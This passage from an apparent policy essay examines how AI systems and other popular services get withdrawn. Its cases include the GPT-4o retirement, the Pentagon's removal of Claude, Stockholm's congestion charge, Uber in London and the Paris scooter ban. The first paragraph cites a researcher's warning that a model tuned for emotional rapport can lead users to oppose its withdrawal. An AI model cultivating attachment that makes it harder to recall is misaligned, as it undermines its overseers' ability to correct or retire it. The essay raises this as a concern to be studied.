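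For some of these users, no new model was an adequate substitute. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tests the complaint that GPT-4o's successors were cold and concludes that they were no less empathetic. If that is right, OpenAI could match the old model on every measure it tracked and still leave people feeling bereaved. The paper also cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional rapport can lead users to oppose its withdrawal. Making a product more lovable may therefore make it harder to recall if it proves harmful.

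Studies of protest posts cannot show how common this attachment was, because contented users had no reason to post. OpenAI's figure of 0.1 per cent undercounts it, because by then only paying users could select GPT-4o, which left out others who would have chosen it. The episode shows that a small minority can get a withdrawal reversed when it comes without warning and the company still has the old model ready to run. Six months later, OpenAI went ahead with the withdrawal despite continued protests.

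### Removing Claude from the Pentagon

The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude models in military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic's terms ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the department's secretary, demanded that Anthropic permit all lawful uses, and the company refused. President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products.

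On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove it as soon as practical and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). That set a deadline of 2 September. Commanders could reportedly seek exemptions for mission-critical work with no viable alternative to Claude.

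Anthropic challenged the government in two courts, because the government had relied on two different laws.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| March | A federal judge in California temporarily blocks the government-wide ban |
| 8 April | The federal appeals court in Washington refuses to suspend the department's separate exclusion of Claude |
| 27 August | The California judge rules that the government illegally punished Anthropic for protected speech |
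| 2 September | The 180-day deadline passes |
| 25 September | The appeals court upholds the department's exclusion by two votes to one |
| 20 October | A news report describes the removal as complete |

From April, Claude was barred from military work, but civilian agencies could still use it. According to MeriTalk, defence contractors could not use it on Pentagon projects but could use it elsewhere. The August ruling did not require the Pentagon to take Claude back. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the government remained free to choose another supplier but could not punish Anthropic more widely for refusing its terms.

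The department missed its deadline. On 31 August it added Grok and ChatGPT to an internal AI portal that already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). On 11 September, nine days after the deadline, it was still preparing to move its classified work off Claude by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A Spanish news report published 228 days after the order, Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026), said the removal was more than a month late and that nobody had explained the delay. By contrast, Reuters reported in March that the State Department had moved its in-house chatbot to an OpenAI model within days.

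Anthropic argued before the appeals court that it had no remote switch to disable Claude. The judges answered that the department could not rely on systems "trapped in amber" and would need new versions, which Anthropic shapes through training. A customer can therefore depend on its supplier even when the supplier cannot switch off the copy the customer already has. The court also accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining each use of Claude separately. That spared the department a slow review, but it also meant removing Claude from uses that nobody had found risky.

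Judge Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had written the law for sabotage, not for a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions. In October a bipartisan group of 17 former officials asked the court to reconsider, warning that the decision would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*).

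The case is good evidence that a large institution can replace a deeply embedded model in well under a year if its leaders insist. But the published dates do not show how much work slowed down, how much the migration cost or whether the new models made more mistakes. The department also replaced one company's AI with that of others, so the switch did not test whether its staff could do the work themselves.

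### Comparing the removals

| | Substitutes | Warning | How deeply people relied on it | Human skill remaining | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Copilot, or ChatGPT through a VPN | None | Lightly, four months after launch | Nearly all | Restored after four weeks |
| AI outages, 2025–26 | Other AI companies' models | None | Heavily for writing trading bots, not for running them | Unknown | Usually restored within hours |
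| GPT-4o, August 2025 | GPT-5, which protesters rejected | None | Daily routines and companionship | Little use to people who missed a companion | Restored within days |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | Newer models | About two weeks | As before, but for far fewer users | As before | Stayed retired |
| Claude at the Pentagon, 2026 | Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok | 180 days | In classified systems and military operations | Untested | Removed after about seven months |

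Of the five withdrawals, only the two that came with warning lasted. Five cases are too few to prove that the warning was the reason, and an outage was never meant to be permanent. But notice gives people time to arrange a substitute, if they use it. The Pentagon added two of its alternatives to the portal two days before its deadline.

How deeply the AI was integrated seems to have mattered more than the size of the organisation. The State Department and the Pentagon are both large bureaucracies, but removing the AI took days for the State Department's chatbot and months for the Pentagon's classified systems. The welfare agency's software would be more like the classified systems, because payments, records and fraud checks all depend on it. If the fault lay in automating the decisions rather than in one supplier's model, the agency also couldn't solve the problem by switching suppliers,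 which was the Pentagon's easiest option.

The table has no case in which an organisation withdrew AI from essential work and gave the work back to people. Researchers are unlikely to create one, because no ethics committee would let them shut down a benefits system to study how claimants were harmed. Most of the systems they can experiment with are ones that people can safely do without.

### Why short removals mislead

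Studies of short outages can understate the effects of longer ones, because people can put off a lot of work for a few hours. Suppose the welfare agency's software normally decides 1,000 claims a day and can decide 1,200 when catching up, while the remaining caseworkers can decide 300. A one-day outage leaves 700 claims waiting, which the software clears in three and a half days. A study of that outage would find a brief delay and no lasting harm. After a four-week outage (20 working days), 14,000 claims are waiting, and clearing them takes 70 working days. If the agency withdraws the software for good, the backlog keeps growing.

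People also behave differently when they expect a tool to return. Italian newspapers and officials expected OpenAI and the regulator to reach a deal, so few companies had reason to hire staff or sign up with another supplier. They would do both if the withdrawal were permanent. Short removals can therefore overstate the long-term harm as well as hide it, because they include the initial confusion but not the recovery. The size of each error depends on the work. A programmer can find another assistant in an afternoon, while an agency that has to train caseworkers may need a year or more.

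How long people had used the system before losing it matters as much as how long they went without it. ChatGPT had been public for four months when Italy blocked it. Almost every programmer and analyst had learned the job without it, and no employer had yet dismissed staff because of it. The Polish doctors had used their software for at most three months before the end of the study. Neither group resembles a workforce that has relied on AI for five years, in which some people have never worked any other way.

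Early studies may also understate dependence because the models were worse. A beginner in 2023 could plausibly have done better after losing a chatbot that got half of its programming answers wrong. Wu describes AI systems in 2026 that write, test and refine trading programs on their own, and found that one working day without AI delayed a third of new releases. The 2024 study of the Italian ban found no reliable fall in output over four days. The two studies covered different people and different work, so the comparison does not prove that dependence has grown. But a better tool gives people more reason to hand over whole tasks and less reason to practise them.

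Better tools could also make it easier to change suppliers, as Catalini and colleagues expect, but that would do little for an agency that needs to return work to its caseworkers. The agency could test how well it copes without the software by switching it off in one district for three months, with extra staff to protect claimants, and comparing that district's speed and errors with those of the others.

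## Votes, public trials and campaigns: when a rollback is accepted

An agency that can manage without its software still has to persuade people to give it up. Officials in Stockholm, London and Paris have had to decide whether to keep something residents had grown used to. None of these cases involved AI, but in each the authorities had real power to end the arrangement, and Stockholm also tracked public opinion for seven years.

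### Stockholm's trial and referendum

In 2006 Stockholm began charging drivers to enter or leave the inner city. The city's Social Democratic mayor had promised before the 2002 election not to do this, but the Green party demanded a trial in return for supporting a Social Democratic national government. Opponents called for a referendum, which they expected to win, and politicians scheduled it for after the trial.

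The trial ran from 3 January to 31 July. Drivers paid €1 to €2 each time they crossed the boundary, up to €6 a day. Traffic across it was 28 per cent lower in January than a year earlier, then settled at 20 to 22 per cent lower (Börjesson, Eliasson and colleagues, 2012, *The Stockholm congestion charges*). When the charge ended, traffic rebounded at once but stayed 5 to 10 per cent below its 2005 level, perhaps because some drivers had found alternatives they preferred.

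Residents voted in September, after several weeks without the charge, and 53 per cent chose to bring it back. The parties that won that month's elections had opposed the charge but promised to respect the referendum result. The charge returned in August 2007.

*The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (Eliasson, 2014) compares six surveys that included the question "How would you vote in a referendum about congestion charges in Stockholm?"

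| Year of survey | Stage | Would vote yes, excluding "don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Trial planned | 43% |
| 2005 | Just before the trial | 34% |
| 2006 | Four months into the trial | 53% |
| 2007 | Four months after the charge returned | 65% |
| 2010 | Permanent | 67% |
| 2011 | Permanent | 68% |

The later surveys weaken the claim in *The Stockholm congestion charging trial 2006*, an earlier paper by Eliasson, Hultkrantz and colleagues, that visible savings in travel time were pivotal to the change in opinion. Belief in the charge's benefits rose only modestly in 2006 and had fallen back to about its 2004 level by 2010, while support stayed high. Support more than tripled from its lowest point even among people who thought the charge had no effect on congestion.

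Fernandez and Rodrik's idea that voters learn whether they personally gain also explains only part of the shift. Support rose about as much among drivers who often paid, from 15 to 53 per cent, as it did among people without cars.

Many people forgot that they had changed their minds. In 2006, 29 per cent of respondents said they had become more positive about the charge that year. A year later, when researchers asked about the same period, only 13 per cent said so. An agency that wants to know how a pilot affects opinion therefore has to ask people before the pilot starts.

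Eliasson reports that people in Helsinki and Lyon, which had no congestion charge, held views much like those in Stockholm before the trial. According to Transport & Environment's *Stockholm votes ‘yes’ to congestion charging*, Edinburgh held its vote before any charge was in place, and a clear majority rejected it. The cities differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that experience of the charge made people in Stockholm more willing to accept it.

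A pilot may win over a hostile public to a bad policy as well as a good one. Support in Stockholm rose by 19 percentage points between the 2005 and 2006 surveys. If a pilot of the welfare agency's software produced the same shift, support would rise from 32 to 51 per cent, enough to win a vote at the end. Some of Stockholm's shift probably reflected real benefits, but nobody knows how much. A majority in favour after a pilot is therefore weak evidence that the system works.

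Stockholm's trial also took away drivers' free use of the roads into the city centre, and most of them came to accept the loss. An authority could withdraw an AI system in the same way, by switching it off for several months, publishing the results, and only then asking people whether they wanted it back.

### Loss aversion and the pull of the status quo

Loss-averse people give more weight to losing something than to gaining the same thing. Eliasson suggests this as one possible reason for the change in Stockholm. Suppose a driver values the time saved on a trip at €1.50, would pay a charge of €2, and counts losses double. Before the charge begins, the driver compares a gain of €1.50 with a loss that feels like €4, and opposes the charge. Once it is in place, abolishing it would save the driver €2, but losing the time saved would feel like losing €3, so the driver opposes abolition.

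This cannot be the whole explanation, because people who thought the charge had no effect saw no time savings to lose. Status quo bias, a resistance to change in either direction, fits them better. It also fits the rise from 53 to 65 per cent after the charge returned for good, but it fits the referendum less well, because drivers had by then been travelling free for weeks and a vote for the charge was a vote for change.

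People may also accept what they think they cannot prevent. Börjesson and colleagues cite an experiment by Schade and Baum (2007) in which participants viewed road charges more favourably if they had been led to believe the charges were certain to come.

A welfare agency would learn more from a survey like Stockholm's than from the GPT-4o protests or general polls about AI. People who agree that governments should regulate AI more strictly may still be unwilling to give up a chatbot they use every day. The agency could ask the same group of people, "How would you vote on ending automated benefit decisions?" before the pilot, during it and after switching the software off.

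### Companies that grow too popular to ban

Stockholm's politicians controlled the trial and its end date. By contrast, a company that launches a service on its own can try to make it popular before any authority reviews it. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Barry and Pollman, 2016) describes companies whose business plans depend on changing the law. Such a company starts in a legal grey area, or breaks the law, and grows quickly, often by selling at a loss. If regulators object, it asks its users to defend it.

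In 2015 New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed capping the growth of the ride-hailing company Uber. Uber added a "de Blasio" option to its app that showed riders a 25-minute wait and directed them to a petition. City Hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days and dropped the plan. When a state department in Virginia ordered Uber to stop operating, the company sent its customers the contact details of the official involved. Within 48 hours the state's transport secretary had told the department not to interfere with Uber's drivers.

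According to Barry and Pollman, this strategy works best when the company can add users cheaply, reach them directly and appeal to both rich and poor. It also works best when the penalty is a fine rather than prison, and when a city or state makes the decision, because a campaign there costs less than a national one. A popular chatbot meets the conditions about users, but the welfare agency's software does not. Claimants never chose it and few would campaign for it, so the department and its supplier are more likely to defend it.

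Most of Barry and Pollman's examples are well-known companies that won, though they also mention some that lost. Their article is therefore better evidence of how the strategy works than of how often it succeeds. Victories also don't always last. In 2018, when Uber was much larger, New York's city council froze most new licences for ride-hailing cars.

### Uber's two refusals in London

London gave Uber a five-year licence in 2012. In September 2017 the city's transport authority, Transport for London (TfL), refused to renew it. Its reasons included that Uber had given misleading information about how it took bookings and had elsewhere used Greyball, software that helped drivers avoid officials, according to Brick Court Chambers' *Chief Magistrate grants Uber London probationary licence* (2018). Hundreds of thousands of people signed a petition to keep Uber. The judge who later heard Uber's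 appeal said the company had "tried to whip up public outcry" instead of accepting blame at once, according to HuffPost's *Uber 'On Probation' After Winning 15-Month Licence In London*.

Uber could keep operating while it appealed. By the hearing in June 2018, it had admitted serious mistakes and conceded that TfL's refusal was correct (Croydon Guardian, *Uber granted short-term operating licence in London*). TfL no longer opposed a licence. The court granted one for 15 months, on conditions that included an independently verified progress report every six months and a duty to tell TfL about changes to the business (Rosehill, 2018, *Why Uber Got A 15 Month Licence To Run In London*).

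TfL then granted Uber a two-month licence and, in November 2019, refused it a licence for the second time. A change to Uber's systems had let unauthorised drivers upload their photos to other drivers' accounts and pick up passengers. At least 14,000 trips took place this way, all uninsured, according to TfL's *Uber London Limited found to be not fit and proper* (2019).

Uber appealed again and kept operating. Westminster Magistrates' Court (2020) had to decide whether the company was fit to hold a licence at the time of the hearing, ten months after the refusal, rather than whether TfL had been right to refuse. By then Uber had tightened its software testing and document checks. Two consultancies, one working for TfL, found that Uber had closed the main gaps. Recorded breaches had fallen from 55 in the third quarter of 2018 to four in the second quarter of 2020. The court granted an 18-month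 licence with agreed conditions and ordered Uber to pay TfL's costs of £374,770.

Uber had 45,000 drivers and three million customers in London by this time. The judge gave it no credit for popularity, and reasoned that a business of that size creates more risk and needs better safeguards. The petition may have put pressure on politicians or TfL, but it does not explain the court's decision. The right to operate during appeals probably helped Uber more. It kept operating for about 19 months in total after the two refusals, earning money while it fixed its faults, whereas Cruise had to fix its own with no driverless revenue in California.

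TfL's threat to withdraw the licence improved the service. Mayor of London (2018) credited the first refusal with forcing Uber to overhaul how it operated. The mayor had an interest in saying so, but the chair of Uber's London board, who had an interest in denying it, conceded in 2020 that a review TfL commissioned had sped up some of the changes. The short licences also made Uber prove itself repeatedly. TfL later allowed longer ones, and the current licence runs for 30 months, until March 2027 (TaxiPoint's *Uber secures new TfL London operator’s licence until March 2027* (2024)).

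Uber never stopped operating in London, so the case tested whether an authority could use the threat of withdrawal to improve a popular service, not whether Londoners would have accepted losing it.

### Paris votes out rental scooters

Rental electric scooters arrived in Paris in 2018. The city later chose three operators, gave them three-year contracts, capped the scooters' speed at 20 kilometres an hour and set aside parking areas, according to Cities Today. Complaints about accidents and abandoned scooters continued. With the contracts due to expire at the end of August 2023, the mayor, Anne Hidalgo, called a public vote and campaigned to remove the scooters.

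On 2 April the city asked residents, "For or against self-service scooters in Paris?" Of those who voted, 89.03 per cent were against. Turnout was about 7.5 per cent, or 103,084 of 1,382,322 registered voters (Future Transport News' *89.03% of voters in Paris opt to ban shared e-scooters*). The mayor had promised to follow the result, and the ban took effect on 1 September.

Riders had reportedly taken more than 20 million scooter trips the year before (Quartz's *Parisians overwhelmingly voted to ban rented electric scooters*), or about 55,000 a day, yet only about 11,300 people voted to keep the scooters. Two of the operators had tried to mobilise their users with free rides on polling day and a social media campaign. But going to a polling station takes more effort than signing a petition on a phone, and tourists and people from the suburbs could not vote.

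The contracts also helped the city, because they ended by default. Uber's licences expired too, but its right of appeal kept the service running.

The low turnout makes the vote a poor guide to what Parisians as a whole wanted. With full turnout, the scooters would have survived if at least 53 per cent of the registered voters who stayed at home had supported them. That is possible, since people annoyed by scooters had more reason to vote than people who found them mildly useful. Travel Tomorrow reported that France's transport minister called the vote a "massive democratic flop". The vote does show that a company can provide millions of rides and still have very few committed defenders.

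### Which political tools have evidence behind them

Governments and researchers have proposed several tools to make a rollback easier to accept. In the table, support for a tool is causal if an experiment isolated its effect, comparative if outcomes differed between places or periods with and without it, and plausible if the case for it rests mainly on reasoning.

| Tool | Support | Main evidence |
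|---|---|---|
| Cap on early scale | Plausible | New York dropped its cap in 2015 after Uber mobilised its riders |
| Notice and phase-out | Causal for certainty, comparative for the phase-out | Schade and Baum's experiment; five months' notice in Paris |
| Substitutes | Comparative | Stockholm's commuters switched to public transport; Parisians could still ride their own scooters |
| Compensation | Comparative for politicians, weak for the public | Stockholm's transport investment deal |
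| Partial restriction | Comparative, with mixed results | Conditions settled the dispute in London but not in Paris |
| Criteria published in advance | Plausible | Stockholm set a traffic target and published the results before the vote |
| Decision-maker shielded from the operator | Comparative | A court in London, City Hall in New York |

Capping the number of users in a pilot limits how many a company can mobilise against a rollback, which makes sense if Barry and Pollman are right that its power comes from its users. But a small trial may also fail to show people what a policy does. Stockholm's full-scale trial of a congestion charge clearly showed the effects on traffic, and officials still ended it on the planned date.

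The experiment supports telling people firmly that a withdrawal will happen, at least if they react to losing a service as they do to a new charge. The evidence for a phase-out is weaker. Paris completed its withdrawal after five months' notice, and OpenAI's second retirement of GPT-4o, with two weeks' notice, also lasted. But both cases differed in other ways from withdrawals that failed. A phase-out also gives opponents more time to organise.

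Substitutes matter most to people who cannot do without. Nearly a quarter of car commutes across Stockholm's boundary disappeared, and almost all of those commuters switched to public transport. Eliasson also cites research showing that people satisfied with public transport are more favourable to road charges. This is only a correlation, but it holds in Stockholm, Helsinki and Lyon.

The effect of compensation depended on who received it. Motorists got back almost none of the revenue from Stockholm's congestion charge during the trial, yet their support rose. Regional politicians had worried that the national government would control the money and cut its other grants to Stockholm. They accepted the charge after the government agreed to a package of road and rail investment worth about €10 billion, and no party proposed abolishing it after that. If a department opposes withdrawing its software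 because it would lose the budget, letting it spend the same money on caseworkers might do more to overcome its opposition than paying claimants.

Conditions on a licence work when they deal with what people object to. TfL's main concerns were about checks and reporting, which Uber could improve while its cars kept running. Paris set speed limits and parking areas for scooters, but many pedestrians remained unhappy because the scooters were still on the pavements. Like London's conditions, California's freeway ban on Waymo was aimed at the known fault.

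Publishing criteria in advance helped Stockholm less than one might expect. The city had hoped for a 10 to 15 per cent cut in traffic and got a larger one, but Eliasson's surveys suggest that belief in the results changed few minds. Criteria may matter more for officials, who can otherwise treat an unclear result as a reason to continue, as France's senators did. Agreeing beforehand to respect a vote seems more useful, since politicians in Stockholm and Paris kept that promise. The mayor of Paris, however, also wanted the result she got.

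Shielding a decision-maker from a company's campaign makes it more likely that the evidence will decide the case, but it does not guarantee a withdrawal. Unlike New York's mayor, London's judge did not need Uber riders' votes, yet the court still let Uber continue. Paris removed its scooters under an elected mayor.

### Whose wishes should count

The democratic objection to many of these tools is that people who use a service have good reasons to want it, and authorities should not design ways to bypass them. Barry and Pollman argue that popular support is usually a good sign that a change in the law would benefit people. New York had added only about 1,000 taxi licences in 75 years, which suited existing owners and left many people outside Manhattan struggling to find a cab. Uber's customers gave politicians a reason to listen to those people. *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024) likewise sees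 opportunities for democratic feedback when such companies defy the law, though it cites earlier work that treats platforms' campaigns as a threat to democratic deliberation.

The people a service harms are often not its users. A pedestrian who trips over a scooter gains nothing from it and never appears in the operator's database. Barry and Pollman accept that popular support deserves less weight when the harm falls on outsiders, when people are likely to neglect their own interests, or when they lack information. Uber's passengers, for example, had no easy way to know that the drivers on the 14,000 trips were unauthorised, because the photo in the app matched the person at the wheel.

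The reply is persuasive about petitions and app campaigns, which reach only users. It does not justify ignoring users, since a blind passenger who depends on a robotaxi may lose far more from a ban than a neighbour gains. A vote open to all residents includes both groups but counts a slight annoyance as much as a serious loss. The result also depends on where officials draw the boundary. Stockholm's city voters approved the congestion charge, but adding the votes from neighbouring municipalities that held their own referendums produced a majority against it. Those municipalities had chosen to vote partly because their residents were hostile to the charge, so the combined total was no more representative of the region.

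A welfare agency would find it even harder to ask the right people. A survey of everyone now receiving benefits would mostly reach people whose claims the software had approved quickly, and would miss people the software had wrongly refused. The agency would also need to contact refused applicants, after caseworkers had rechecked their claims.
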